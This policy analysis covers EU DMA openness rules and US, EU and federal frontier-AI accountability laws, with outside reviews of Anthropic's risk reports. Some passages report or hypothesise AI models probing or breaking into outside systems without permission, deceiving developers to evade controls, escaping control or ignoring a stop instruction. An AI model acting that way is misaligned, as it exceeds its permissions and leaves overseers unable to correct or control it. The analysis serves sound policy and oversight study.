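Meta and Apple have both attached fees to rivals' access. Meta offered to admit rival chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee, but the European Commission found that their providers could not sustain it. The Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones. In April 2025, the Commission told Apple that its terms for these stores appeared to break the law. The investigation covers Apple's fees, its eligibility rules and the number of steps a user needs to install a rival store.

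### Messaging and data portability

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) has the most detailed account of what happened after the DMA took effect. The Commission enforces the DMA, so it was reviewing its own work, and it relied heavily on reports from companies the law binds and companies that hope to benefit from it. The document is therefore more useful for its facts than for its judgments.

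Article 7 of the DMA requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. So far it applies only to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta had to publish its technical and commercial terms for connecting, first for one-to-one messages. It added group chats in September 2025 and has until September 2027 to add voice and video calls.

The first two services to connect to WhatsApp, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025, 20 months after Meta published its terms. BirdyChat combines messaging with office tools, and Haiket turns speech into text. The European Commission says these launches confirm demand for interoperability. They show that two start-ups saw an opportunity, but the Commission does not report how many people use either service, and it acknowledges that it is too early to judge the effect. Several established messaging companies expressed interest but had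 not connected by April 2026.

The slow timetable may explain some of this, since few people will replace WhatsApp with an app that can't call their friends. Cennamo and Meyers describe a deeper problem, which is that people have less reason to install a second app if they can reach everyone from the dominant one. A rival that competes on privacy may also lose its main attraction if its users' data passes through the dominant service. Messaging is free to users, so prices are a poor measure of whether competition has increased.

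Few people seem to use data portability. Many of the tools that the largest platforms offer under the DMA were first built to comply with the GDPR's portability right, in force since 2018. Roughly 40 outside companies are connected to these tools. One of them, Fabric, turns a person's exported data into background information for AI agents.

The European Commission calls the effect "already tangible" and says thousands of people are using the tools to download their data. But each of these platforms normally has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so thousands is a tiny share. The right was meant to help people change services, but the Commission doesn't report how many of them have done so. People may simply have little use for a file of their old posts. A tool that completes a switch could do better. Apple and Google are developing one that moves messages, photos and passwords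 between iPhones and Android phones, and they released a test version in December 2025.

Under Article 6(7), companies that need access to an operating system can ask Apple, Google or Microsoft to open a particular function. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions it released in response to 22 of them. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response to them. Some requests may have been unreasonable, or for functions that already existed. Even so, a right to ask evidently leaves the operating system's owner with much control over what rivals get. In Google's case, the Commission later specified the functions itself in its July 2026 order.

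### Browser choice screens

The best evidence on actual use comes from web browsers. Since March 2024, the DMA has required Apple and Google to ask phone users in the EU which browser they want, instead of giving them Safari or Chrome by default. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, measured the effect on Firefox, Mozilla's rival browser. They compared its daily use in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. This comparison should cancel out any change that affected Firefox everywhere, such as a new feature.

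From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones than it would have had without the law, but only 12% more on Android. Across both kinds of phone, the gain was about 26%.

Apple and Google implemented the same rule differently. Apple showed the browser choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari. It later showed the screen again, without a "Not Now" button, to people who still had Safari as their default, and gave the chosen browser Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset phones and usually left Chrome in its prominent position. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a screen, so Google's slow rollout probably explains much of the difference.

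Mozilla supplied the data, and two of the paper's authors work there. Anything else that changed only in the EU, such as extra advertising for Firefox, would also appear in the comparison as an effect of the law. But the sharp break on iPhones in March 2024 is hard to explain without the choice screen.

The Commission's document relies on weaker figures, all from browser makers. For example, it reports that Firefox's daily iPhone users doubled in Germany and France, but its source, Mozilla's *Browser choice?*, attributes part of that growth to new features. Akesson and colleagues put the average gain on iPhones across the EU since the law took effect at 60%. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* counts how many times people picked Firefox on a choice screen, not how many kept using it.

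A small browser can also grow by a large percentage without changing the market much. Firefox averaged about 4.8 million daily phone users in the EU over the study period, out of a population of roughly 450 million. In *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, Vasquez Duque (2026) examined choice screens on Windows, on Android and under the DMA, and concluded that they made no meaningful difference to market concentration. He also argues that people have misread an earlier study of Android as proof that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's share. In his view, they extrapolated from Russia and Turkey, even though Turkey never required users to make a choice.

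The two findings are compatible because choice screens helped Firefox find users but did not seriously threaten Safari or Chrome. A regulator could count this as a success if it wanted to keep smaller competitors in the market, but not if it wanted to end a company's dominance. Akesson and colleagues also mention a study by Pape and Rossi, which found little evidence that rival map services gained traffic after Google changed its search results under the DMA.

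### Prices and investment in banking and telecoms

Browsers and messaging apps are mostly free, so evidence on prices has to come from other sectors. Under the EU's open banking rules, almost all banks must let approved payment companies see a customer's account and make payments from it if the customer agrees. Banks can't charge for this basic access. Legislators hoped the rules would create an alternative to card payments. Cennamo and Meyers report that banks spent heavily on the system but that take-up has been modest.

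A study of open banking policies in 49 countries by the economist Tania Babina and colleagues found that adopting such a policy led to more investment in financial technology companies. In their model, however, more competition can raise prices for some customers. Lenders that can see applicants' accounts can make better offers to safe borrowers, but they may charge more to people who are costly to serve or prefer to keep their data private.

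Telecoms regulators have the longest experience with openness requirements. When European countries opened their telephone markets in the 1990s, the former monopolies owned the copper line into nearly every home, and building a second one would have made little economic sense. EU law allowed national regulators to make these companies share parts of their networks at a regulated price. Many regulators followed a plan called the ladder of investment, in which a new company starts by relying on the former monopoly's network and gradually builds more of its own.

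Many companies entered the market, and Europeans got cheap and widespread internet access. The effect on investment is less clear. New entrants spent heavily on equipment for the copper network, which may have delayed their move to faster fibre. Incumbents had less reason to build fibre they would have to share. In Britain, the former monopoly began building fibre on a large scale only after the regulator promised lighter access rules.

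Cennamo and Meyers nevertheless consider the system quite successful at promoting investment and competition, and say that Europe's fibre market is more competitive than America's. An earlier study, published in 2012 by the economists Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller, supports the critics. They analysed more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years and found that access regulation reduced investment, both by individual companies and across the industry.

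The effects of openness requirements depend heavily on which part of the network regulators open. Sharing underground ducts can cut the cost of building a new network by up to 80%, according to a Commission estimate that Cennamo and Meyers cite. Sharing them does little harm to innovation because there is little about a duct to improve. AI models are close to the opposite case, since developers compete mainly by improving them.

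### The regulator's choices

Cennamo and Meyers divide the decisions behind an openness mandate into four steps. Apple and Google, which have an interest in narrow mandates, supported their project, but the steps also include questions that a supporter of broad mandates would have to answer.

| Step | Decision | Main tests or options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Does the market need a mandate? | An important and lasting bottleneck; weak competition; an owner that competes with those who need access, or strong network effects; no good reason to refuse |
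| Where | Which functions should open? | Interfaces at the edge of a system, or its core |
| How much | What standard of access should apply? | The same inputs as the owner's own services; the same results; fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms; transparency only |
| How | Which safeguards should apply? | Access charges; delays for new investments; limits on purpose; dispute resolution; periodic review |

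All four decisions apply to AI, but the answers differ between parts of the industry. A leading model is an important input but probably not a lasting bottleneck, because open models catch up with its general abilities within months. Cennamo and Meyers also advise caution in young markets where companies are still trying out different business models. Both points count against requiring companies to release weights as a competition measure. The case for opening a phone's operating system is stronger, because people rarely change phones to get a different assistant and the company that controls the system has its own assistant to promote.

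Access to closed models through an API is harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to companies that make programming tools, but they also sell programming tools themselves, which gives them a reason to treat these customers badly. Cursor, one such company, uses models from several developers, which limits what any one of them can do to it. Cennamo and Meyers would reserve the strictest access rules for cases where competition is failing. Until there is evidence of that here, a regulator could only require developers to publish their access terms and explain refusals.

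They consider it safer to open a system's interfaces than its core. For AI, a regulator could start by letting customers take their conversation logs, test results and fine-tuning data to another developer. If Xu and colleagues are right, making experience easier to reuse would also reduce the risk of an openness trap, though they don't claim that any particular portability rule would work. The GDPR's record suggests that the exported data would have to work in the new product with little effort from the customer.

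The standard of access determines how easily a company can formally comply while giving its rivals something worse. Requiring the same inputs gives outsiders the same interfaces as the company's own products, which is easy to check but may force the company to rebuild those products. Requiring the same results costs the company less but invites disputes about whether a rival's assistant is slow because of the phone or its own software. The order on Android relies largely on a same-results standard, "equally effective" access, so the Commission can expect such disputes.

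Cennamo and Meyers generally favour letting the owner charge for access, although they accept that free access can be simpler when a regulator can't work out a fair price. AI developers know their own costs far better than any regulator, so a fair price is hard to set. But the model by Xu and colleagues shows the danger of ignoring price. At a minimum, a regulator that imposes openness should monitor what the developer charges before and after the requirement takes effect.

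Temporary exemptions for new investments, such as the lighter rules for British fibre networks, suit AI less well. A fibre network earns money for decades, whereas an AI model may lose its lead within months. An exemption long enough to protect the developer's investment could last until rivals no longer wanted access to the model.

Cennamo and Meyers warn regulators not to require evidence of demand before opening a system, because rivals can't point to customers for a product they can't yet build. This is a good reason to start a mandate without such evidence, but not to continue it indefinitely without any. Their last safeguard, periodic review, is useful only if the regulator records from the start how many people use the connected services, how many switch, and what they pay. For messaging, the Commission has so far published only the number of services that connected.

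## What accountability laws require of large AI developers

The EU and four American states have passed accountability laws for the most capable AI models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Who the laws cover

The American laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with a total of more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. At a realistic rate, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard choice in 2023, would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

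Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under the American one. The base model of DeepSeek R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet R1 performed nearly as well as the best closed models when it appeared in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, notes that the European Commission can deal with such cases by designating a smaller model directly. Illinois has no equivalent power.

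Under the states' second test, a company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a safety framework. In Illinois, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's bill originally covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, but legislators replaced that test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

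The revenue test partly addresses Doctorow's objection because it exempts start-ups from the most expensive duties. It also exempts well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell yet.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan think the law should start with the company rather than the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025, they argue that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. They also argue that rules about individual models are poorly suited to the many risks that come from a company's conduct, such as how it guards its weights and what it does with unreleased models. They suggest covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion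 a year.

A spending test would exempt a university that trained one large model, and a company couldn't avoid it by keeping each training run just under a computing limit. But a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would fall outside both a spending test and a computing test.

The state laws already mix the two approaches. A training run brings a company within the law, but several duties then cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, goes further. It would also start from 10²⁶ operations, but a "large" developer would need both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but had no revenue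 would therefore belong to neither group. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is an odd choice when the same abilities take less and less computation to produce.

### What they must assess and publish

Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

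The definition leaves out information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles the marginal-risk test, except that a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another company's chatbot gives the same one. The rule therefore avoids the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

The EU's list of risks is longer. CSIS notes that it includes large-scale manipulation, violations of people's rights, disruption of infrastructure and harm to the environment.

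A large developer describes how it manages risk in a document called a frontier AI framework. In Illinois, the framework must explain which abilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

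The statute leaves each developer to set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, and the state can then penalise the developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises to halt deployment at the first sign of a dangerous ability therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider its options. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. The duty to publish the framework only partly offsets that incentive, because outsiders can criticise a weak framework but the statute gives them no way to reject it.

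A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found this requirement in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and concluded that only modest bills that mirror what companies already do became law. This fits Gold's complaint that frontier companies help write the rules, although modest bills are also easier to pass in any legislature.

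When a company launches a frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

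The EU's AI Act states its duties more briefly. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission released in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Signatories send their safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to reduce risk.

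### Reporting incidents

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU's Code sets the deadline by the type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

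The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Illinois counts four kinds:

- access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, without authorisation, if it results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

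Thieves could therefore copy a company's most capable model, and the company would owe Illinois no report on the theft until somebody was hurt.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. For OpenAI, these systems included American and Australian government websites. The Illinois definition would not cover such a case if nobody was injured and no model deceived its developer in the way the statute describes, even though a regulator would want this kind of early warning.

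The FRONTIER Act would count theft of model weights and loss of control as incidents even when nobody is hurt. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so companies would have to guess whether an agent that briefly left its test environment qualifies.

Incident reports go to the state of Illinois, which exempts them from its freedom of information law. The state's emergency management agency will publish anonymised totals each year, starting by 1 January 2029. Large developers must also send the agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are also confidential, but they give officials some information about models that the public may never see.

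### Who checks the developer's work

Outside audits have been the hardest requirement to enact. CSIS reports that the California and New York bills both required them at some stage, but the requirement was removed from each bill before it became law. Developers in both states must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

Illinois kept the requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

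The auditor must determine whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company that carefully follows a weak plan should pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The statute forbids either one to hold a financial interest in the other and forbids the company to make payment depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient. For security, the company may also stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, which could make a disputed finding hard to defend.

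In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Lau and colleagues describe the two laws as creating state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but the Code asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find qualified ones. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, a power none of the state laws gives an attorney general.

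### Penalties and starting dates

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 1 October 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵, or designation | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
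| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published | None |
| Usual incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Outside check | Evaluators, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 per violation |

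New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. Unlike California, however, New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the state can tighten the details without another vote in the legislature.

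Connecticut's law is much narrower. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. These provisions cost developers little, and they may help uncover problems that a framework or an audit misses, since employees can know of dangers that their company has left out of its documents.

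The EU has by far the strongest powers. The Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mostly concerned other parts of the Act. It proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and to give the AI Office more power over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The proposal left the 10²⁵ threshold and the August 2026 start of enforcement unchanged.

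### A stolen model and an injured patient

Corvane AI is a fictional company that has trained frontier models and earned $2 billion a year since 2026. It launches a new model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, on 1 March 2028. At 9:00 on 5 June, its security team learns that thieves have copied the weights and used the model to attack a hospital's network, injuring a patient. The injury makes the theft a critical safety incident in California and Illinois.

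| Date in 2028 | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Framework already online | Framework must be online; yearly statement of owners and contacts on file |
| 1 March | Publish the transparency report | Publish the transparency report |
| 6 June, 9:00 | If lives are still in imminent danger, alert an appropriate authority | Same |
| 8 June, 9:00 | No deadline | Report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
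| 20 June | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | No further deadline |
| 2 August | Publish any material change made to the framework on 3 July, with reasons | Same |
| During the year | No audit | Hire an auditor; publish the results within 30 days of receiving them |

The Illinois report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a plain statement of what happened. The statute doesn't separately require Corvane to warn other hospitals or take the model off the market, but if Corvane's own framework commits it to either, breaking that commitment is a violation.

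If Corvane sends both reports on 12 June, it is on time in California and four days late in Illinois. For a first violation, Illinois can fine it up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its yearly revenue. If Corvane also sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code, its European deadline was 10 June, and the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its yearly revenue, or $60 million, for breaching the AI Act. A company this size could treat the Illinois penalty as a minor expense but would have to take the European one seriously.

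### The federal drafts

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have copied much of the state template into federal law, including published frameworks, transparency reports and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It set fines of up to $1 million per violation and counted each day as a separate violation.

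It also went beyond Illinois on audits. Each large developer would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and every six months after that. The verifier would have judged whether the developer had complied and whether its safeguards were adequate. The government could have ordered extra audits after an incident.

In return, the draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This was far narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI, and general laws would have stayed in force. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most, and saw a problem in separating rules on development from rules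 on use. For example, a chatbot law that forces a company to retrain its model regulates both.

The sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It keeps a yearly compliance audit for large developers and uses the licensed verifiers only for very large ones. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

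The verifiers would have the difficult task of deciding whether mitigation is adequate, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, because licensed experts can change their methods as models change, whereas technical standards written into a statute would go out of date. But weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of mass death is a political judgment as much as a technical one, and the bill would leave much of that judgment to private organisations.

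The government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe. That is a serious threat, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anything exposed its mistake. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft would also have shielded verifiers from liability. That would have removed another reason for them to be careful.

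Neither text is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

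Illinois has prepared for a federal law that does not override state rules. A company can satisfy SB 315 by following a federal standard the state has designated as equivalent, but the standard must include outside audits. The corresponding provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

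The accord's promise of outside auditors goes further than California and New York law, which let developers decide whether to use them. But no statute penalises a company for breaking the accord. The accord also binds only the companies that signed it, and Amazon, for example, did not.

### Civil liability

Developers owe all of these duties to the government. The patient in the Corvane example gains nothing from them directly, because SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue over a violation and any fine goes to a state fund. To get compensation, she has to rely on civil liability, the ordinary law that makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause. SB 315 leaves her existing rights intact.

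In a negligence suit, she would normally have to prove that Corvane owed her a duty of care, that its security was unreasonably poor, and that this caused her injury. Causation would probably be the hardest to prove, because the thieves chose to attack the hospital and Corvane would argue that they could have done it with another model. The accountability laws might help her, since American courts can often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and an auditor's criticism of Corvane's security would help her lawyers.

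Liability also covers small harms that the frontier laws do not. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about a discount fare. The airline had to pay, rather than the company that built the chatbot. The online shop would be in the same position if its chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist.

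The EU is making some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A separate directive on AI liability would have eased the burden of proof in negligence cases, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

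Liability is limited mainly because a company can't pay more than it has. A disaster that killed thousands of people could cost many times what Corvane is worth, and beyond that point a larger disaster costs the company's owners nothing extra. The threat of lawsuits is therefore weakest for the risks that the frontier laws single out, which is a good argument for requiring precautions in advance.

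Some legislators would let developers limit their liability by publishing safety documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from SB 315, proposed to protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published both documents would therefore not be liable for harm it caused through carelessness short of recklessness.

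## Whether accountability duties change what developers do

A duty to publish a safety report does not by itself make a model safer. Suppose the fictional developer Corvane tests a new model and finds that it sometimes carries on after a user tells it to stop. The duty will change what Corvane does only if the report includes that result, someone outside the company can tell how serious it is, and Corvane loses something by selling the model anyway. The loss might be a fine, a large customer or a few of its best researchers. If Corvane expects such a loss, it may fix the model before anyone reads the report, so the duty can work without visible punishment.

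*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what they disclose. Judged as a source of evidence, the law could succeed before it changes any company's conduct, provided the evidence is good.

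### Standards that developers write for themselves

The state can hold a company to its own safety framework, but a vague framework commits the company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored much higher by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

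Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

The scores cover companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, and depend on criteria that the researchers, all at SaferAI, chose. Because the study came out just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it provides a baseline. Someone would have to score the frameworks again to find out whether the law has improved them.

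One early sign is discouraging. Anthropic has a long-standing voluntary safety policy and now also a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the second document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that only Anthropic's staff use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Calvin is a critic, but one would expect this arrangement under a law that penalises companies for breaking their own promises, because a cautious lawyer would keep the ambitious promises in a different document.

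Loose wording also makes violations hard for outsiders to prove, because the company that wrote the rule can explain afterwards what it meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

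A developer can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. A new threshold may be better than the old one, but the company sets the threshold it has to stay below.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A developer whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous abilities faster than outsiders can follow, so Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this acceleration.

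The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

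The public report therefore understated the acceleration and Anthropic's own uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November. From August to October it had studied internal test scores and training records and interviewed staff, but it did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, by a subjective estimate.

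Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But the same reason could justify removing a good deal of embarrassing material, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

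On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed to the announcement. The filing's legal status may have contributed too, because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors, which gives them a stronger reason to be frank than a $1 million fine does.

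METR (2026) had already found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic also disclosed a failure of its own in August. Over 11 months, it had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without the classifiers that screen for bioweapons (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, credited it for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose (*Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*). Lawmakers who want more admissions like this face a difficult choice, because a company that is heavily fined for an honest report may disclose less in the next one.

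### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

An outside review is worth less if the developer can suppress it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report, or to redact any passage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. For the November assessment, METR had far more data, controlled its own conclusions and could say where an important redaction had occurred. This is an improvement, because a company that vetoes a review may leave no sign that it existed.

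Other outside checks are harder to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on them as inconsistent and, by some analyses, getting worse. Developers often mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods.

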